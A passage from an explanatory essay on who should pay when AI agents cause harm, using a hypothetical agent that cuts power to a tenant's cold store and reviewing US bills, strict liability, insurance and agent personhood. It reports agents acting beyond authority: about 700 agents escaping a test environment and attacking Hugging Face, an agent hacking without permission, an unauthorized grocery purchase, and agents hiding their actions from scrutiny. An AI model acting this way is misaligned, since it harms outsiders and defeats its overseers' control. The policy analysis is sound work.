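Ayres and Balkin add that replacing a human agent with an AI system should not lower anyone's duty of care. This could mean that the owner is liable for the agent's misreading just as an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness, which would amount to vicarious liability. Or it could mean only that the owner must choose and supervise the software carefully, in which case a careful owner would owe the tenant nothing.

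### Scaling responsibility by autonomy

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, adapts the levels used for automated cars to AI agents. Level 1 agents do narrow tasks under close supervision, while Level 5 agents choose and carry out tasks with little human involvement. An agent's level depends on how broad its functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and what it can access. Users would bear most of the liability at the lower levels, and developers would bear more of it at the higher ones. "Developers" includes everyone who built the model or the surrounding software, and the brief suggests that they often be held jointly responsible so that victims need not work out which company was at fault.

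Interface asks whether the user should have worded an ambiguous prompt more carefully or the developer should have built an agent that could interpret it. The levels are meant to help courts answer this by showing how much control each party had. Because they are a guide to reasonable care, a party that took such care would still have a defence, although the brief suggests that strict liability might suit Level 5.

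The cold-store agent would probably be around Level 3, since the owner decided when it should act but the agent decided how, within one building. The brief is inconsistent about this level. In its summary, responsibility starts to move to developers at Level 3, but in its main text users are still in charge there. Turning approvals on would give the owner more control, so a single setting could also change the agent's level. Because the levels describe products rather than instructions, an order to cut circuit 14 and an order to cut "everything not in use" would fall at the same level.

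If less control always meant less liability, users might hand tasks to highly autonomous agents without much thought. Interface therefore wants users to remain responsible for choosing an agent carefully. It adds that the British government must authorize self-driving cars before people can use them, while users of AI agents have no such official assurance of safety.

### Three bills in Congress

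Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act that September. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* summarizes it section by section. In October 2026, after a series of hacks by AI agents, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) outlines its main provisions. In one of the hacks, about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

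| Bill | Who is liable, and for what | Main defence or limit | Does it reach an ambiguous instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties or unreasonably dangerous products | Deployers are normally liable only if they substantially modify or intentionally misuse the system | Yes, if the misreading shows a defect |
| RISE Act | Creates no new liability; protects developers when professionals such as doctors use their AI to serve clients | Developers must publish technical documentation, and lose protection if they are reckless | Only in professional work |
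| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators who know their agent will recklessly cause harm by hacking; developers who lack reasonable safeguards and should know it can hack | The operator did not know, or the developer had reasonable safeguards | Only if the wrong reading leads to hacking |

The AI LEAD Act would help the cold-store tenant most. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes the bill's phrase "failure to exercise reasonable care", so at least part of the bill keeps a fault test. The tenant could sue the product developer over the missing approval step, and should be able to claim for the lost business stock because the bill covers harm to businesses as well as consumers.

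A vague order is neither a substantial modification nor intentional misuse, so the court would dismiss the owner from the federal case if the developer was solvent and before the court. The tenant could presumably still sue the owner for negligence under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the owner could have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. The owner could seek repayment from the developer, though that is worth little if the developer has no money. The bill would also make unreasonable liability limits unenforceable, which might remove the $6,000 cap in the owner's contract.

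The RISE Act would not affect the cold store, because running a warehouse is not a learned profession. Suppose instead that an accountant tells an agent to "clear out last year's files" and it deletes a client's tax records. If the developer had met the bill's conditions, it would be immune and the client would have to claim against the accountant. The bill's rationale, that a trained professional can judge when to rely on a tool, is less persuasive when the tool acts before the professional can check its decision.

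The AI Agent Accountability Act would not cover the cold store either, because the agent used access the owner had given it. It would fit Alice's case better. She had told her agent to ask first and had no idea it would hack anyone, so she should not be held responsible, while the companies would have to show that their safeguards were reasonable. But because operators are responsible only if they know about the danger, the Act could encourage them to give vague orders and avoid finding out how the agent carries them out.

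None of the three bills appears to have become law. Reports differ on whether the AI Agent Accountability Act was formally introduced. Graham (2026) reported on October 1 in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill had been introduced, but LaCasse wrote the next day in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the senators had announced plans to introduce it. Bills that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

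In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced a fourth bill with a confusingly similar name, the AI AGENT Act. An earlier draft would have required agents to act transparently in the user's best interest, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). That duty might help someone whose agent bought a useless ticket, but the cold-store tenant was not the agent's user.

### The cost of proving fault

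Critics of all these proposals object that fault is expensive to prove. Suppose the tenant has a 60% chance of recovering $90,000, so the claim is worth $54,000 on average. If lawyers and technical experts would cost $60,000 that the tenant could not recover, suing would not be worthwhile. Some members of the Singapore group thought it might be almost impossible to show what went wrong in a trained model, partly because nobody can say exactly how much training data is enough.

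Others in the group replied that courts already deal with complicated evidence and can adapt. A majority thought the common law could handle many cases involving AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor, made a similar point about the common law's flexibility at a Senate hearing, though he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Gabriel Weil, another law professor, is more worried. He warns that an agent might commit an act that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable under existing law (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026).

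Weil's warning applies better to Alice's case than to the cold-store case, where the victim could plausibly sue several parties for ordinary negligence. But courts can adapt the law only by deciding cases, and they will decide few if victims can't afford to sue or companies settle. Legislators could make fault cheaper to prove by requiring companies to keep records or by telling courts to presume fault when records are missing.

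A second argument for keeping fault as the test is that it gives principals a reason to be careful. An owner who never had to pay would have less reason to word orders clearly or read the agent's lists. This is a good argument for holding careless owners liable, but it does not justify leaving the loss with the tenant when nobody was careless.

On the earlier figures, the product developer's customers suffer about 20 losses of $100,000 a year. Suppose an approval step reduces these to four, two of which happen because owners click without reading. The other two, totaling $200,000 a year, happen even though everyone took reasonable care, and are the residual loss. Even if proving fault cost nothing, the tenants who suffered these two losses would recover nothing in negligence, because no one was at fault.

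## Proposals that make someone pay without proof of fault

A legislature could make someone pay for those two losses, and for many others, even if nobody was careless. It is hard to decide who should pay because the choice affects how careful everyone else will be.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing accident losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent them at the lowest cost. A party that has to pay for losses will take any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents. This approach is simple when only one party can prevent the harm. But Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, stresses that harm from AI agents often depends on what the developer, the deployer and the victim all do, so the law has to give each of them a reason to be careful.

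In the cold store case, both the wording of the order and the design of the agent affect the risk. On the earlier figures, an approval step costs $140,000 a year, made up of $100,000 paid by the developer and $40,000 worth of its 2,000 customers' time. Suppose owners can also reduce the risk, at a cost of $40 a year each, by naming the equipment in their orders and reading what the agent sends them. The table compares the results, using invented numbers for the owners' care.

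| Who takes care | Losses a year | Cost of losses | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | $2,000,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Owners only | 8 | $800,000 | $80,000 | $880,000 |
| Developer only | 4 | $400,000 | $140,000 | $540,000 |
| Both | 2 | $200,000 | $220,000 | $420,000 |

If the developer always had to pay in full, it would add the approval step, because spending $100,000 a year on it would save $1.6 million. But the owners would have no financial reason to spend $40 on wording their orders carefully, so four cold stores a year would spoil instead of two.

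If owners always had to pay in full for the harm, they would word their orders carefully, but the developer could save $100,000 a year by shipping an agent that never asks for approval. Owners don't know how often the agent misreads orders, so they can't tell that the approval step is worth paying extra for. If they knew, they would in theory pay for it, because it costs only $70 per customer and would reduce a careful owner's expected loss from $400 a year to $100. Herbosch would have developers give deployers the information they need to decide how far to rely on an agent.

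A fault defence can make both the developer and the owner careful. Suppose the developer pays unless the owner was careless, in which case the owner pays. An owner would then rather spend $40 on care than face an expected bill of $200 a year. The developer would add the approval step too, because it would still pay for every loss that careful owners suffered.

However, the defence has to move the loss to someone who could have influenced what happened. Reducing the tenant's award because the tenant ignored an alarm gives tenants a reason to answer alarms, but reducing it because the owner typed a vague order would only punish the tenant for the owner's conduct.

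### Who should bear the residual loss

A well-applied negligence rule would also make both sides careful, but the tenants would still bear the remaining $200,000 a year. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders.

One reason to move this loss to the developer is that the product's price would then include it, adding $100 a year per customer to a $6,000 subscription. An owner who gains less than $100 a year from letting the agent control a freezer would do better to exclude the freezer. Under negligence, the owner never sees this cost. Herbosch explains that negligence rules can make people careful without discouraging them from doing too much of a risky activity. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that no court would yet require.

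The case for leaving the loss with the tenant is that tenants know what their stock is worth and can insure it. An insurer can pay for spoiled food without a lawsuit, which may cost far less than suing to recover the same $200,000. But this tenant did not know that an agent controlled the power, so neither the tenant nor the insurer could account for that risk. Leaving the loss with the victim therefore seems more defensible when the victim chose to use the agent than when the victim is an outsider.

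### The argument for relying on existing law

The Trump administration prefers relying on existing liability law to writing new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing law would be more effective. President Trump has added that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

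Bessent's statement describes strict liability better than it describes existing law, which usually makes victims prove carelessness or a defect. Weil warns that some agent harms leave no one liable, which also counts against relying on existing law. Stanciuc cites the main American hacking law, which requires proof of intent. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds gaps, especially for the companies that develop models.

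The law is uncertain even for ordinary misreadings. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who thinks it is unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they tell a model to do.

### Making the deployer answer for the agent

Schneier proposes extending vicarious liability to software. The warehouse owner would then have to pay whenever a human caretaker would have been negligent in doing what the agent did, even if the owner had chosen and supervised the agent carefully. The owner could still argue that the tenant was partly at fault, or that the agent had departed entirely from its task, like an employee on what the law calls a "frolic".

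Vicarious liability removes the need to prove the owner's fault but still holds the agent to a standard of care. If the panel had been labelled only "circuit 14", so that a reasonable caretaker might have made the same mistake, the tenant would lose.

It would also reproduce the problem in the table, where owners are careful and the developer is not, unless owners could recover part of their payments from the developer.

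Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, argues that liability for principals is not enough to control AI agents. An agent can protect its principal from lawsuits by obeying the law, but also by hiding what it did. Liability for principals would also constrain an AI agent less than a human employee, because only the employee can be sued personally. O'Keefe adds that an agent able to estimate its principal's liability must already be able to reason about what the law requires, so it would be simpler to build agents that follow the law directly.

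The point about evasion is weak in the cold store case, because the agent posted a list of everything it had switched off. Building agents to follow the law would also not have been enough by itself, since an agent that took a closed door as proof of disuse would have seen no legal problem. O'Keefe's argument is more persuasive for capable agents that knowingly harm outsiders to achieve their principals' goals. Even then, it supports adding to vicarious liability, not rejecting it, because someone still has to compensate the victim when an agent breaks the law.

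### Strict liability for developers

Courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. In Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), Deven Desai argues that this rule could apply to a company that loses control of AI software it meant to keep isolated. An English court held in 1868 that anyone who keeps something likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage. Desai acknowledges that the rule excludes activities in common use. It therefore probably doesn't cover the building-management agent, which did ordinary work and did not escape.

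Legislators would therefore have to create a new rule to cover misread instructions. Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has written a model bill, which it summarizes in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). A 2025 bill in the Rhode Island Senate closely follows Weil's ideas. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026.

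| Proposal | What triggers liability | Who pays | Defences and limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | An AI agent harms a third party | The developer | Reasonable care is not a defence | Discussion draft |
| Rhode Island bill | An AI model injures a non-user by conduct that would be a tort or crime if a person did it | The developer | No liability if the user, or a company that modified the model, intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it | Does not appear to have become law |
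| Future of Life Institute bill | A frontier model causes catastrophic harm | The frontier developers involved | Deployers and users are exempt; it is no defence that the model "acted on its own" | Model text |
| Blackburn draft | An AI system causes harm, including property damage | The developer, under strict liability, negligence or warranty | Limits on contractual waivers | Discussion draft |

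The CLAIM Act would suit the cold-store tenant well. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and the tenant is a third party. The tenant's benefit would depend heavily on whether "developer" means the company that trained the model or the one that turned it into a product. The product developer is the better one to hold liable because it decided to ship the agent with approvals off. The economics also favour letting the developer recover money from a careless owner.

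The Rhode Island bill works like vicarious liability, with the developer in the employer's place. A human caretaker who cut the power to a running freezer would probably be negligent, so the tenant would meet the bill's first condition. But the owner could probably have foreseen that a vague order might lead the agent to switch off something important, and the developer would then owe nothing. An owner who knew that misreadings sometimes happen but took every reasonable precaution might not be liable either, because foreseeing a risk is not in itself careless. The bill is therefore better suited to Alice's case in the Singapore hypothetical, where the user had no reason to expect her agent to hack anyone.

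The Future of Life Institute's bill would not apply to the cold store. It covers only general-purpose models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and are capable of causing catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Even without any precautions, the product developer's customers lose $2 million a year, so the damage would have to be 500 times as large to reach $1 billion. The bill lets claimants add up harm over 12 months, which leaves open whether many small misreadings by one widely used model could together reach the threshold.

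Catastrophic risk is also the main concern in much of Weil's work. In a 2024 article, Weil proposed strict liability for developing the most advanced systems, along with punitive damages for accidents that could easily have been far worse. No company could pay for a catastrophe, so courts would have to deter one by making companies pay for near misses. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes changes that cover both the conduct of AI systems and catastrophic risks. Spoiled goods in a cold store are rarely a near miss for anything larger, so ordinary compensation would be enough.

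### One party pays first

A pay-first rule makes one party compensate the victim promptly, then leaves that party to recover money from whoever else was responsible. Britain already applies such a rule to self-driving car crashes, with the car's insurer paying first. In the cold store case, the owner might pay the tenant $90,000, after a reduction for the ignored alarm, and then seek $40,000 from the product developer. The tenant would not have to show why the agent misread the order.

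The owner or the owner's insurer, rather than the tenant, would now have to investigate the misreading. An insurer that handles many such claims can hire experts once and reuse what it learns, whereas a tenant with one claim might spend $60,000 to recover $90,000. The rule works badly if the first payer can't recover much. Under the liability cap in the earlier example, the owner could collect only $6,000 from the developer and would bear the other $84,000.

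A product liability proposal from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would allow developers, distributors and deployers to be held jointly and severally liable, with shares that reflect each party's actual contribution to the harm. It would void contracts that move a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. These rules would make an award easier to collect, but the victim would still have to show that the model was defective to win one. Blackburn's draft similarly combines joint and several liability with limits on waivers.

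Whether the owner or the developer should pay first is debatable. The tenant can easily identify the owner, who is nearby and a party to the lease. The developer is harder to identify but can spread the cost over thousands of subscriptions. Paying first seems reasonable for a business that rents out property and already carries insurance. It would be much harsher on a private person whose agent damaged a neighbour's property, unless the law also required insurance.

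### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Strict liability does little for a victim if the liable party can't pay. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed combining it with compulsory insurance. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been strictly liable for harm to outsiders, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. "Operators" included deployers and companies that kept control of a system without deploying it themselves. A victim's own fault would have reduced the award. The European Commission instead proposed the AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

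A building-management agent might not have counted as high-risk, but the same idea could apply to it. Insurance with risk-based premiums would also give the product developer a reason to change its default setting. Expected losses per customer are $1,000 a year with no precautions, $200 with an approval step, and $100 if owners are careful too.

Insurers can only charge for differences in risk that they can measure, and most have little data on how often agents misread orders. Some are excluding AI from ordinary policies. Requiring companies to buy insurance would then effectively ban products that nobody will insure. That might be sensible for an agent that controls a chemical plant, but seems excessive for one that books flights. A law could start with the more dangerous uses and require companies to report losses, so that insurers can price the less dangerous ones later.

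A compensation fund would pay victims without deciding who is liable. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) uses "stick" for ordinary liability, "carrot" for immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits, and "net" for no-fault compensation. The United States has had such a fund for vaccine injuries since the 1980s. A tax on each dose pays for it, and the law protects manufacturers from most lawsuits.

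A fund could help with losses too small to sue over. Haykel recounts how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs in February 2025. The journalist had logged the agent into a grocery account but had never authorized it to buy anything by itself. No lawyer would take that case, but a fund could pay after checking the log. However, handling the claim might cost more than the eggs, and a refund from the company would be simpler.

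A fund can make everyone less careful. If every developer paid the same levy, a developer that removed its approval step would save $100,000 a year while the others shared the cost of the extra losses. The fund could charge higher levies to companies with worse records, or recover its payments from parties who were clearly careless. Either change would require some of the investigation the fund was meant to avoid. The fund must also define the losses it covers, and a disappointed customer can easily claim that the agent misunderstood an instruction.

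### Agents with their own assets

Another proposal would make AI agents legal persons that can own money and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, under which they could be "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission did not adopt the idea. Companies are already legal persons without being human, so people can support the proposal without believing that software is conscious or deserves moral blame.

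If the cold-store agent were a legal person with $10,000 in its account, the tenant could sue it without arguing about whether the owner or the developer was careless, but would recover only $10,000 of the $100,000 loss. If the agent's liability replaced everyone else's, the owner and the developer could protect themselves by keeping its account nearly empty. A law could prevent this by requiring the agent to hold enough money or insurance. But the tenant's protection would then come from that money or insurance, which a legislature could require the owner or developer to provide without making the agent a legal person.

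Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein defend personhood on different grounds. They argue that future AI systems with goals of their own would have more reason to cooperate with people if they could own property and make contracts. This would matter for an agent that cared about losing its assets, but there is no reason to think the cold-store agent did. It also believed it was doing its job correctly.

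Other recent work rejects personhood for AI agents but does not treat them as simple tools. Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) describes a paper by Jason Allen and Florian Gamper, who argue that liability must ultimately fall on humans or existing legal persons. Jones Walker, a law firm, discusses a paper by Gervais and Nay that separates an entity's legal status from the attribution of its conduct. A court could therefore treat the agent's misreading as the owner's or the developer's act without treating the agent as a person. The tenant would then get the remedy that personhood is meant to provide, but from a defendant more likely to have money.

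### Innovation, small firms and unlimited exposure

Developers object that liability without fault will discourage useful products. Senator Lummis's office says outdated rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk" even when trained professionals use their tools, according to NBC News. But the Senate Judiciary Committee argues in its summary of the AI LEAD Act that liability leaves companies free to innovate because it doesn't prescribe how they build their systems. In the cold-store example, the developer's extra cost would be only $100 a year on a $6,000 subscription.

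The objection is stronger when an agent replaces something more dangerous. Suppose human caretakers would spoil 30 cold stores a year and the agent would spoil 20. If owners or developers had to pay for all the agent's mistakes but only for the caretakers' careless ones, some owners might keep the caretakers because their mistakes would cost less in damages. Vicarious liability avoids much of this distortion by applying the same standard to both. Herbosch also points out that the benefits of AI agents can go to people who don't pay for them. A developer that has to pay for all the harm but can't charge for all the benefits may produce too little of a worthwhile product.

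Small firms face a different problem, because their losses are less predictable. On these figures, a start-up with 20 customers would expect one residual loss every 50 years, but that $100,000 loss would consume most of its $120,000 yearly revenue. Insurance can spread the risk if it is available at a fair price. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophic-harm bill avoids the problem by exempting start-ups, deployers and other downstream businesses. An exemption from ordinary liability would be harder to justify, since a small firm's agent can spoil as much food as a large firm's.

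The product developer's exposure could be very large if one flaw affected every customer at once. Suppose a bad update made the agent cut the power to all 2,000 customers' cold stores in one weekend. The losses would come to $200 million, while the developer collects only $12 million a year from those customers. A $20 million liability cap might keep the developer in business, but the tenants would recover only a tenth of their losses. Without the cap, the developer would go bankrupt and the tenants might recover even less.

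The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power since 1957. Plant operators must carry insurance, and if the damage from one accident exceeds that cover, all the operators contribute to a shared pool, up to a limit. AI developers could do the same for rare mass failures, while each developer would pay for harm from its own systems' ordinary misreadings of instructions.
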